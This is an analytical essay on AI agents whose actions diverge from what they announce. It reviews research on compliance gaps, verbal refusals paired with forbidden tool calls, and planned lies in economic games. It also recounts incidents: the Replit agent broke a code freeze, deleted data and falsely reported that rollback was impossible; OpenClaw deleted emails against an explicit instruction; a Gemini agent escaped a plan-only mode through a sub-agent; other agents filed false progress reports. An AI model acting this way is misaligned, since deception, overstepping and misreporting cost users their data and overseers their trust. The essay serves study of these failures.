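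The possibility of a silent change causes trouble even when the plan hasn't changed. If the leader might drop the plan without signalling, the driver behind could mistake an ordinary turn for a sign that he has, and go another way. Similarly, if an agent sometimes revises its plans silently, its user can't easily interpret anything unexpected in its log. If three reports are missing from the archive, the agent may have left them alone for a good reason or lost them.

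A checker therefore has to ask both whether the agent had a good reason and whether it told the user in time:

| | Told her before acting | Told her afterwards or never |
|---|---|---|
| New information justified the change | Justified revision | Sensible action, but she was relying on an outdated plan |
| Nothing justified the change | Unreliable, but she could object | Broken word |

When an agent openly replaces one announcement with another, the checker should compare its later actions with the new one. To decide whether the change was justified, the checker can look in the log for information that arrived between the first announcement and the departure from it, such as the edit dates. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives a similar task to a model judge, which awards its top score for logical consistency only if earlier information explicitly justifies every action, claim and transition.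 The order matters because an agent can easily come up with a reason for a change it has already made.

A good reason for changing a plan may still not be good enough if other people depend on it. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, represents this as a price for each step that changes. Suppose a new plan is worth 100 and changes eight steps, while a patched version of the old one is worth 97 and changes two. If planning itself is free and the price per step is σ, the agent should patch the old plan when

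$$97-2\sigma>100-8\sigma$$

which means when σ is above 0.5. Language models have made planning cheap, and Tewari argues that when it costs nothing, the only reason to keep an inferior plan is that others rely on it. If the user never read the announcement, the price might be close to zero. But the agent usually has no way of knowing whether she read it.

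## Why agents depart from what they announce

Suppose the user asks the tidying agent to open each report before archiving it, in case somebody still needs it. The agent replies, "I'll open each one first," and then moves all 38 with one command. The log shows that the agent didn't do what it said, but not why. It may have skipped the reading because that was quicker and left the folder looking just as tidy. Its training may have shaped what it writes more than what it does. Or it may never have intended to open the reports, and said it would so that the user wouldn't object.

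A reminder might stop an agent from taking shortcuts but probably won't stop one that intends to mislead, so it matters which of these happened. Other mismatches have simpler causes. An agent may promise something it has no tool to do, or lose track of the order of its steps during a long task. Sometimes a program has misread what the agent wrote.

### Agreeing to a procedure and then taking a shortcut

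Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested whether models follow instructions about how to do a job. In the main task, a model had to check 50 files by reading each one individually, but it also had a batch tool that could process them all in one call. The compliance gap is

$$\text{CG}=\text{VCR}-\text{ACR}$$

where VCR is the share of sessions in which the model says it will follow the procedure, and ACR is the share in which the log shows that it did. With the default wording, six models read no files individually in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and followed it in none, which is the largest gap possible.

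The wording of the request may explain part of this result. Shin sums up the default as "check these files", which doesn't sound like a ban on the batch tool. When the prompt said "do NOT batch read", compliance rose to 90–100% in four of the six models, but stayed at 0% in GPT-4o and reached only 10% in Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's behaviour under the default wording is still hard to excuse, because a user who is told that the agent will read each file can reasonably rely on that.

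Telling the models that the deadline was tomorrow also raised compliance, from zero to at least 30% in every model and to 100% in three of them. This is odd if the models were skipping steps to save effort, since a deadline is a reason to hurry. Perhaps any sign that the job mattered made them take the procedure more seriously.

Shin then took the batch tool away from three of the models, and average compliance rose from 0% to about 75%. Llama reached only 24%, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100%, so those two could evidently do the job as instructed. Without the batch tool, though, they had no obvious shortcut, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether they would do what they announced when one is available. More encouragingly for users, a single correction partway through the job fixed the problem in all 30 sessions with the default wording.

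Compliance also varied greatly with the kind of procedure:

| Instruction | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Mask personal data before analysing it | 4% |
| Read three sources individually, then compare them | 20% |
| Report on each file before going on to the next | 63% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% |

Shin attributes the pattern to training on human feedback, in which people compare texts that models produce. Raters can see whether an answer gives reasons, but not whether the model masked the personal data before it started. Models skipped the masking step even though that task offered no batch tool, which is the best evidence that shortcuts don't depend on a tempting tool. However, Shin didn't compare models trained with different rewards. Recording reasons may also have scored highest because language models tend to do it anyway.

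Shin also offers a proof that a gap between what agents announce and what they do is inevitable when training rewards only text. Shin correctly argues that two agents that write the same sentences earn the same reward, even if only one of them reads the files as promised. But this means only that training favours neither agent. To conclude that a gap is inevitable, Shin also has to assume that training favours agreeable promises and that agents drift towards whatever takes least effort. Both assumptions are plausible, but they are claims about how training works in practice, which the mathematics doesn't establish.

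The proof doesn't cover agents whose training also rewards their actions. But rewarding results alone might not help much, because an agent rewarded for finding all the errors in a set of files gets the same reward if it finds them the wrong way.

This study has a single author, and the OpenAI models in it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, are several generations old. Newer benchmarks have found related failures. *MANTRA* (2026) ran six models on 285 tasks governed by procedural manuals, and none reached very high compliance. Missing tool calls accounted for 76% of the failed checks, and weaker models tended to make changes before looking anything up. In *AgentLTL* (2026), most violations concerned the order of tool calls. Both results fit Shin's finding that models skip steps. But both benchmarks check only whether agents followed a set procedure, so they don't measure how often an agent agreed to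 a step before skipping it.

The natural remedy for shortcuts is software that supervises the procedure while the agent works. Blocking a forbidden call doesn't show the agent how to continue within the rules, so *MENTOR* (2026) adds that guidance. Small open models with this guidance followed procedures better than proprietary models without it.

### What a reader can learn from the text

Shin's boldest claim is that nobody, human or machine, can detect the compliance gap from an agent's text alone. The argument rests on a standard result called the data processing inequality. Let *B* be what the agent did, *Y* the text it wrote, and *f(Y)* the verdict of someone who has read only the text. Then

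$$I(B;f(Y))\le I(B;Y)$$

where *I*, the mutual information, measures in bits how much one thing tells you about another. The inequality means that a reader can't get more information about the agent's behaviour out of the text than the text contains. It sets a ceiling, but the ceiling could be high or low.

Suppose that half of all tidying agents open the reports as they promised. Of those, 90% mention a specific detail from a report in their closing message. Only 20% of the agents that skipped the reading do so, by guessing from file names. A user who believes only the messages with details will be right 85% of the time. She would need one bit of information to be certain whether the agent read the reports, and she gets about 0.4 bits from the text, so the inequality holds even though she catches 80% of the agents that skipped the reading.

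Shin reaches a ceiling of zero by looking only at the *residual*, *B* − E[*B* | *Y*], the difference between what the agent did and the average behaviour a reader would expect from its text. The proof then assumes that the residual has the same distribution whatever the text says, but in the reports example the distribution depends on the text. If reading the reports scores 1 and skipping them scores 0, the expected score after a message with details is 0.82, so the residual is either 0.18 or −0.82. After a message without details, the expected score is 0.11, so the residual is either 0.89 or −0.11.

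For any yes-or-no behaviour, the assumption can hold only if the text reveals nothing about what the agent did or settles the matter completely. Shin rules out the second case by requiring that the same text can accompany different behaviour. The theorem therefore establishes only that readers can't detect the gap from text that contains no information about it. Only experiments can show whether agents' texts are that uninformative.

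In Shin's experiment, nine volunteers who saw only the text sorted 29 items into genuine, partial and false compliance. They agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The majority recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. This score covers only the honest sessions, so raters who distrusted every message would also have scored zero, even though they would have caught every shortcut.

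Six language models judged the same items and were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, with a best score of 60%. Guessing among three categories would give about 33%, so the text probably carried some information. A program that read the logs was right at least 95% of the time on a simpler yes-or-no version of the question. A user who can check the log should still do so.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

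A refusal can also be an announcement of intent. An agent that writes "I won't open the patient records" has committed itself to leaving them closed, just as the tidying agent commits itself when it writes "I'll delete nothing."

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether models that refuse a request in words also refrain from acting on it. They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law, and asked for things the rules forbade, such as access to protected data. Some requests used role-play or similar pressure. The 17,420 results also include those from legitimate requests, which served as a control.

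In one version, the instructions told the model to check that each request was authorised before calling any tool, and to refuse unauthorised requests with an explanation. The researchers still found 219 cases in which a model made a forbidden call and then refused in its final message, about 5% of the runs with these instructions and a forbidden request. Each of the six models did this at least once.

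With the safety instructions, models also made a forbidden call in some of the runs where they refused, from 1.0% of them for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. When the instructions instead encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79.3%.

In some of these cases, the model may not have departed from what it announced. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final message, which the model wrote after its tool calls had finished. A model could have looked up a record, realised that it shouldn't share it, and then refused. "I can't share that" would then be a true statement about what it was going to do next. They acknowledge this possibility, but note that 167 of the 219 cases involved exactly one forbidden call, which they find difficult to attribute to exploration. But a model that looked up one record and then decided not to share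 it would also make exactly one call.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) report results in *Before Retrieval Begins* that are harder to explain this way. They gave seven small open models harmful requests along with the address of a relevant web page, which the model could choose to fetch. In 33.6% of the cases where a model fetched the page, it also refused the request in writing in the same turn. Fetching a page does little damage in itself, but it was a first step in the task the model was refusing.

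Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose their words and their tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly affected the words. Their most striking evidence is that GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in place of personal data in its message while passing the real data to a tool. Some of their other results fit this explanation less well. Safety instructions in the prompt affected tool calls, raising the share of GPT-5.2's runs with no forbidden call from 31% to 73%. In one run, Claude recognised the request as an attempt to manipulate it, then reasoned that it could go ahead because the tools had their own access controls, and this reasoning seems to have led to the call.

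In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside five open models. They first gave each model similar harmful requests in two separate runs, one in plain chat and one with tools available. They then counted how many of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools.

Next, they estimated an internal refusal signal by comparing each model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were available. In all five, a weak signal helped predict an unsafe call. For a pair of runs, one with an unsafe call and one without, the signal was weaker in the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time. Finally, they restored the signal to its level in plain chat and counted how many unsafe calls this prevented.

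| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to an unsafe call with tools | Unsafe calls removed by restoring the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 90% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 34% |

Restoring the signal mostly stopped models from calling tools, and at least 80% of the calls they still made were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. Gemma's 90% also comes from a small number of unsafe calls. Command R used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rate of unsafe calls isn't evidence of good judgement.

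No model contradicted itself within a conversation in this experiment, because the refusal and the call came from different runs. The requests also differed in wording, since the versions with tools named particular tools. Gupta and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the change came from having tools and how much from the phrasing.

A model's words and actions seem to be loosely connected, since training it to refuse in writing can also change its tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained seven models on written refusals, with no tool calls in the training data. Harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points in three models that kept at least 94.9% of their ordinary tool use. In the other four, the training also damaged ordinary tool use, so their results are hard to interpret. The study used only one training run per model.

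Better training on text could therefore help somewhat, but developers should also train and test the tool calls directly. Blocking forbidden calls is a useful backstop. When Cartagena and Teixeira did this, less private data reached the models' replies, but the models kept attempting forbidden calls about as often.

### Planning to say one thing and do another

An agent's mismatch between word and deed looks more like a lie if it had planned the mismatch before it spoke. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested this by putting language models in groups of five to play economic games. Each round had three stages:

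1. Each agent privately wrote down what it intended to do and what it would tell the others.
2. The agents announced their intended actions in turn, each seeing the announcements before its own.
3. Having seen all the announcements, each agent privately chose its action.

The agents then saw everyone's choices and rated how much they trusted each other before the next of ten rounds. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, five diners split the bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive meal, but if everyone orders it, each earns 2 points instead of the 3 they would get if everyone ordered the cheap one.

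When all five agents used the same model, the share of announcements they broke depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In Weakest Link, the reward depends on the lowest effort any agent makes, so an agent gains little by misleading the others about its own effort. Claude kept its word in all 1,000 of its choices in this game. A developer who tested it only on this game might conclude that it never breaks its word.

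In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the mismatches were already in the agent's private plan. The agent wrote that it would announce one action and take another, and then did so. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements were planned this way. The agent apparently meant its announcement and changed its mind after hearing the others. That can be sensible if another player has just offered to make the sacrifice, although the rules gave the agent no chance to announce the change.

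The experiment made planned deception easy. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own outcome, asked separately what it would do and what it would say, and stressed that the final choice was private. The last prompt also repeated the agent's private plan, which probably helped the agent stick to it. That plan is what the agent wrote before speaking, and may not be what determined its choice. These rates show what models can do when they have a reason to mislead, but they don't estimate how often an ordinary assistant lies to its user.

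Agents also sometimes broke their announcements without hurting anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents usually announced the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, and earned almost the full 3 points each. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.

Mixed groups were worse for agents that took announcements seriously. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Among GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others said they would, but the others treated announcements as non-binding and ordered the expensive meal whatever Llama announced. Llama's losses were larger when it spoke last, because it then had more misleading announcements to go on.

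Agents sometimes became more honest in their announcements with experience. When all the agents were Claude, they broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 agents playing each other did not improve. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both at first promised the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive meal, and their ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, although they still ordered the same meals.

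If an agent misleads on purpose, its incentives need to change. Giving it a record that others can check may help, as it seems to have done with Claude, but the GPT-5.2 agents could also see each other's records. Reminding the agent to follow its announced plan seems less promising, because it hasn't forgotten the plan. A developer who can read the agent's private plan could compare it with the announced one before the agent acts, as long as the agent still writes its private plan down.

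### Which premise fails

The redundancy argument requires that an agent's statement match its aim (accuracy) and that the agent then act on the statement (follow-through). An agent that plans to order the expensive meal but announces the cheap one fails on accuracy. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 mostly failed on follow-through, because its announcements usually matched its plans but it later changed course.

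Shortcuts are harder to classify. If Claude Sonnet 4 meant to read the files when it agreed to, and then used the batch tool because it was available, it failed to follow through. If it agreed only because helpful assistants usually reply that way, it had no such aim, and its statement was inaccurate. Shin's logs look the same in both cases. Asking the model for a private plan first, as Shi and colleagues did, might help to distinguish them.

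When a model writes a refusal and also makes a forbidden call, either accuracy or follow-through may have failed, or both premises may hold. A model that writes "I won't open the records" and then opens them has failed on follow-through if it meant the refusal. If separate processes produced the sentence and the call, the model may have had no single aim for the sentence to match, in which case accuracy fails. But a model that opens the records and then writes "I can't share these" may be stating its aim truthfully and keeping to it, while leaving out that it has already opened them.

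After a failure of follow-through, the user was right to believe the agent when it spoke but needs to keep watching it. In a failure of accuracy, the agent's statement was already wrong when it was made, so she needs other evidence of its aim before it does anything she can't undo. Its early actions might provide that evidence if it took a shortcut or agreed out of habit. They are less reliable if it is misleading her on purpose, because an agent willing to write "I'll archive them" before deleting the reports can also create an empty archive folder to make the statement look true.

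## Plans and reports that misled users

Outside experiments, people have lost databases and email because they relied on what an agent told them or on an instruction they thought it was following. No one lost anything when a model in an experiment promised to order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one.

Users often say afterwards that the agent lied, but they use the word for several different faults. The agent may have said something false, or broken an instruction without mentioning it. Or the product may have a setting that does less than its name implies, which is the company's fault and not the agent's. In one of the most destructive cases, the agent said which command it would run and then ran it, and none of these faults occurred.

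### A true announcement before a disastrous command

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata) describes moving a website to Amazon's cloud one evening in February 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and tracks what it manages in a *state file*. He had just changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of his existing infrastructure and started building it all again.

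Grigorev noticed because the list of new resources was far too long. He stopped the job and told Claude to find the duplicates and delete only those, while he copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed a live course platform he ran on the same setup. Claude then announced, "I will do a terraform destroy," explaining that Terraform could remove the resources more cleanly because it had created them.

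He thought this was logical and let it go ahead. The command destroyed the live platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work and all its automatic snapshots. He found out when he saw that the course site was down. He upgraded his Amazon support plan to get help quickly, which added about 10% to his cloud costs. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

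A say-do check would have passed this announcement, because the agent ran the command it named. Grigorev had missed that the agent had earlier unpacked the archive, which changed what "destroy" would remove. This is close to a counterexample to the sufficiency premise of the redundancy argument. The agent apparently stated its aim honestly and acted on it, and Grigorev understood the command and could have objected, but he still needed information that only the agent's actions showed. A defender of the argument could answer that the announcement was not clear enough, because it named the command without saying what it would delete. An announcement that mentioned the course database would surely have stopped him.

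Grigorev blames himself. Claude had advised him to keep the two projects separate, and he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

### A lost instruction and a misleading label

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent with access to her email, to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it, "don't action until I tell you to." She was relying on that instruction rather than on anything the agent had announced, but OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

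Yue had used the same workflow for weeks on a small test inbox, and she wrote that its success there had made her overconfident. According to her, the real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation, replacing it with a shorter version that left out her instruction. If so, the agent could no longer see the instruction when it violated it. The test inbox couldn't have revealed the problem because it was too small to trigger compaction.

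Afterwards, the agent accurately reported that it had broken her instruction. It also said it had saved a rule to its memory requiring it to show her the plan and get her approval first, and it promised, "It won't happen again." A saved rule is probably safer than one in a conversation that the software may shorten, but the promise adds no further protection.

A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reported a different problem in the forum thread *Planning-Mode outbreak*. The agent had twice begun making changes while "Planning" was switched on, once while the user was still refining the plan. A reply called the name a misnomer, explaining that the mode makes the agent think harder but still lets it act, so a user who wants only a plan has to tell it to make no changes. If the reply is right, the label misled the user, and the agent said nothing false and broke no instruction.

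The Antigravity complaint is a single report, with no log and no stated loss. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) lists a superficially similar case that would be more worrying. A Gemini agent in a plan-only mode reportedly started a second agent that had permission to edit files, and used it to make the changes. A clearer label would have prevented the Antigravity complaint, but stopping the Gemini agent would have required a restriction that also covered any agent it started.

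### A broken code freeze and a false report

In the best-known case, an agent disobeyed an instruction and made false statements. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, and LatestLY quotes the standing instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." The agent ran a database command anyway and, as Fortune (2025) reported, deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin seems to have discovered the loss when he returned to the project after a break.

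The code freeze in this case was only a request, which the agent could ignore. Lemkin later complained that Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze, and that the agent had broken another one seconds after he posted about the problem.

The false statements came before and after the deletion. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's complaint that the agent had covered up bugs with invented data and lied about a unit test. After the deletion, the agent told him he couldn't restore the database because it had destroyed every version. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as undoing database changes, although that description applied to the development environment and Lemkin had lost live data.

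This false statement made the agent's mistake look worse than it was, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to save face. It was more likely a guess that the agent stated as fact. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had "panicked" when it saw empty query results, an explanation that Fortune repeated. We should treat this as cautiously as the claim about rollback, because both are the agent's own account. The deletion itself is better supported, since Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it. He said that Replit was separating development databases from live ones, improving rollback and working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. Most of the other details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots.

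In two more cases in the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, an agent made false statements without breaking an instruction. In one, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 said it had saved files to disk when they existed only in its conversation. The user asked it twice to check, and it said again that it had saved them. The files disappeared when the software compacted the conversation. The user was right to be suspicious, but the agent could repeat its claim without looking at the disk. Listing the folder would have shown whether the files were there.

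In the other, Grok told a user for months that edits submitted to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, were in an internal review queue. It gave ticket numbers and a turnaround time of 48 to 72 hours. Grok had no such queue to use, and admitted this when the user confronted it. The case combines what Tang and colleagues call an empty commitment with false reports of progress. The false claim was harder to check than the missing files because the queue was supposedly inside the company.

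### What collections of incidents show

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience gathered nearly 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI alongside signs of trouble and included an image or a link to a conversation. A language model discarded all but 183,420, and a stronger model scored those from their text and screenshots. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold.

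These numbers don't measure how often agents misbehave, because nobody counted the sessions that went well. Wider use of agents could account for much of the growth. The evidence for individual incidents is also uneven. The model gave 516 of the 698 the lowest qualifying score, and the researchers acknowledge that some screenshots may be fake.

The study classes all 698 incidents as "scheming-related", a category that includes acting against a user's wishes without hiding anything, so the total is not a count of attempts to deceive. It includes the incidents involving Grigorev's database and Yue's emails, although their own accounts suggest that a misplaced file caused the first and a lost instruction caused the second.

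METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applies a narrower standard in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 cases, the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived somebody, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitoring or erased evidence from the logs. This is good news for anyone who checks an agent's statements against its logs, but an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue.

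### Plans, logs and reports in 5,851 coding sessions

To see what agents do in ordinary use, rather than in the dramatic incidents people post about, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real developers' work with coding agents. They translated each plan, log and closing report into a sequence of actions, classified into six types such as reading, writing and executing, and compared the sequences.

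Suppose an agent says that it will read a configuration file, edit some code and run the tests. It reads the file, runs the tests and only then edits the code. Its report lists the three steps in the planned order:

| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, execute, write |
| Report | read, write, execute |

The log contains at most two of the three planned steps in the planned order, either "read, write" or "read, execute", so its divergence from the plan is

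$$\text{Div}=1-\frac{2}{3}\approx 0.33$$

The agent carried out all three steps here, so it abandoned none. If it had never run the tests, it would have abandoned one of the three steps, but divergence would be the same. In the real sessions with a recoverable plan, divergence averaged 0.36, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps.

The six types are so broad that they can hide a departure from the plan. Searching for text in the test files counts as "execute", just as running the tests does, so an agent that promised to run the tests but only searched them could have a divergence of zero.

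To find out whether a report is closer to the plan or to the log, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich use a *repair index*:

$$\text{Rep}=\frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)-\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

where *R* is the report, *P* the plan, *L* the log and LCS the length of the longest series that two sequences share. In the example, the report matches all three steps of the plan and two steps of the log in order, so the index is (3 − 2)/3, or 0.33. Every claim in that report is true. A reader would still come away with the wrong idea, because she would assume that the tests had run on the edited code.

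Across all sessions with the three records, the median index was zero, so reports were generally no closer to the plan than to the log. But the index tended to rise as the agent departed further from its plan (rank correlation 0.55), and in the sessions with the largest departures, the report was typically closer to the plan.

Part of this pattern follows from how the index is calculated. When the log contains the whole plan in order, any series that the report shares with the plan must also be in the log, so the index can't be above zero. The maximum possible index rises as the log diverges from the plan. But a higher maximum doesn't guarantee a positive index, so the typical result in the most divergent sessions still needs explaining. Comparing each session with a report from another session would show how much of the effect is due to what agents write.

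Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich can't say why reports would come to resemble the plan. Training may favour a coherent story, or agents may base their summaries on the plan. After a long job, the plan may also be the clearest account of the work left in a compacted conversation.

The reports also left out most of what the agents did, mentioning on average 9.4% of the actions in the log. A model that saw only the report could reconstruct only about a fifth of the log, even at the level of action types. Some omission is unavoidable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The measure also treats all omissions alike, whether the report leaves out a file listing or a deletion, though only the deletion is likely to matter to the user.

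Departing from the plan didn't seem to make the work worse. Developers were about as likely to later change or remove lines the agent had written whether or not it had departed from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). This is good evidence against treating every abandoned step as a failure, and it fits the idea that agents often revise their plans for sensible reasons. But it doesn't measure whether users knew what the agent had done. A developer might keep every line of an agent's code while wrongly believing that the agent had tested it.

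The sample limits how far these results generalise. Claude Code produced 82.9% of the sessions, and all of them were about coding.

They also tried and failed to measure how many claims in the reports were false. They used a language model to check whether the log supported each claim. On 99 claims that a person also judged, the two agreed 56% of the time, barely better than chance (kappa = 0.185). The checker accepted 67% of these claims, while the person accepted only 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the checker's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims, which is probably too low.

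The claims that the person rejected are informative even so:

| Claim in the report | What the log showed |
|---|---|
| All tests pass | Searches of the test files, but no test run |
| Changes pushed to the remote copy | Edits and a status check, but no push |
| Pull request created | Inspection of earlier automated checks, but no request created |

### Reports that claim too much

A claim can also be wrong when the log contains all the right commands. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied claims that were false or went further than the agent's records could support. They drew on SWE-chat too, so their study isn't an independent sample of developers. They started with claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, and checked them against the records. They sorted 339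 claims into four categories:

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent pushed a finished change to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | 14 pending to-do items, when the folder held ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | One component blamed for silent audio, with no test that isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a check of the previous version |

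The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong in two categories.

One agent said "Done" after merging the changes correctly, passing 225 tests and pushing the result to the main project. But the user wanted the result in a particular pull request, which tracked a branch in somebody else's copy of the project. The user discovered the mistake because the pull request still showed conflicts. The log contained a merge, a test run and a push, so checking only that those steps had happened would not have revealed the mistake.

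In another case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and told the user that it should start normally. The user tried it immediately and it hung. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting instead that the test with the stand-in succeeded and that start-up in the real program remains to be checked, which would take hardly any more words.

Claims that a user noticed and an agent admitted may not be typical, so we can't tell from the categories how common each error is. To estimate how often reports contain unfaithful claims, the researchers annotated a separate random sample of 435 work reports. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37%) and two or more in 100. Some of the errors were minor, and an agent can do good work but miscount the files it changed, so an unfaithful claim doesn't necessarily mean that the job failed.

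Sorting out the admitted problems took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, although the median activity time was under six minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages about these problems, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably with software that still didn't work rather than with the report.

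Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra their list of error types and has it check each claim against the records that came before the report. They compared it with the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims:

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

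Macro-F1 combines missed claims and false alarms into one score, giving equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims.

This result is far more encouraging than that of the checker Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had to abandon, but the scores aren't directly comparable because that checker used a much smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two studies asked somewhat different questions. FaithDetector's developers also made the annotations it was scored against. It still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight and sometimes flagged claims that were fine. In one session, a package file was missing, and the agent successfully ran the installation command that normally creates it. FaithDetector flagged the agent's claim that the command had created the file, because the agent hadn't checked afterwards.

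## A model of the reader who has both words and actions

When an agent's announcement and its action log disagree, the user has to decide how much weight to give each. A natural starting point is the Bayesian observer, roboticists' model of someone inferring a goal from actions. But the model makes four assumptions that don't hold for a text log: the possible goals form a short, known list, the action costs are known, the observer sees the actions in order as they happen, and the machine doesn't state its goal.

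### Why a text log defeats the basic observer

The possible goals of a tidying agent are hard to list. It might archive the reports, delete them, compress them, merge the duplicates or upload everything to another service. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) identifies dependence on hand-written goal lists as a shared limitation of Bayesian methods when instructions are open-ended. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that we can guess most of an animal's drives, such as feeding and fleeing, but researchers still dispute what drives language models have, if any. Because the observer's probabilities must add up to one, she will divide all her confidence among the wrong goals if the true one isn't on her list.

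Effort is hard to use as evidence of a goal because a command that deletes a folder takes no more effort than one that lists it. Mistakes are also a problem. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) note that methods like Ramírez and Geffner's assume the goal is always achievable. Suppose an agent trying to archive some reports accidentally deletes the only copies. No plan for archiving contains that step, so the observer rules out archiving and becomes certain that the agent wanted to delete the reports. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead model an agent that plans a limited distance ahead, acts, and then plans again. In one of their puzzles, an agent wastes a key and can no longer reach the gem it wants, but their observer still infers which gem it wanted.

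Language models can supply some of the knowledge that the observer lacks. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads a maze's rules, such as that each door needs two keys, and builds the planning problem from them. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal and compares that with what the person did, so the method doesn't need explicit costs. Either approach might work on a log, using the tool descriptions as the rules.

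An ideal observer reaches the same final probabilities whether she reads the log forwards or backwards. But a user who reads it after the job ends can't act on an early clue, however legible it was. If she sees only part of the log, she may also reach different probabilities from the ideal observer's.

### Allowing for an agent nobody understands

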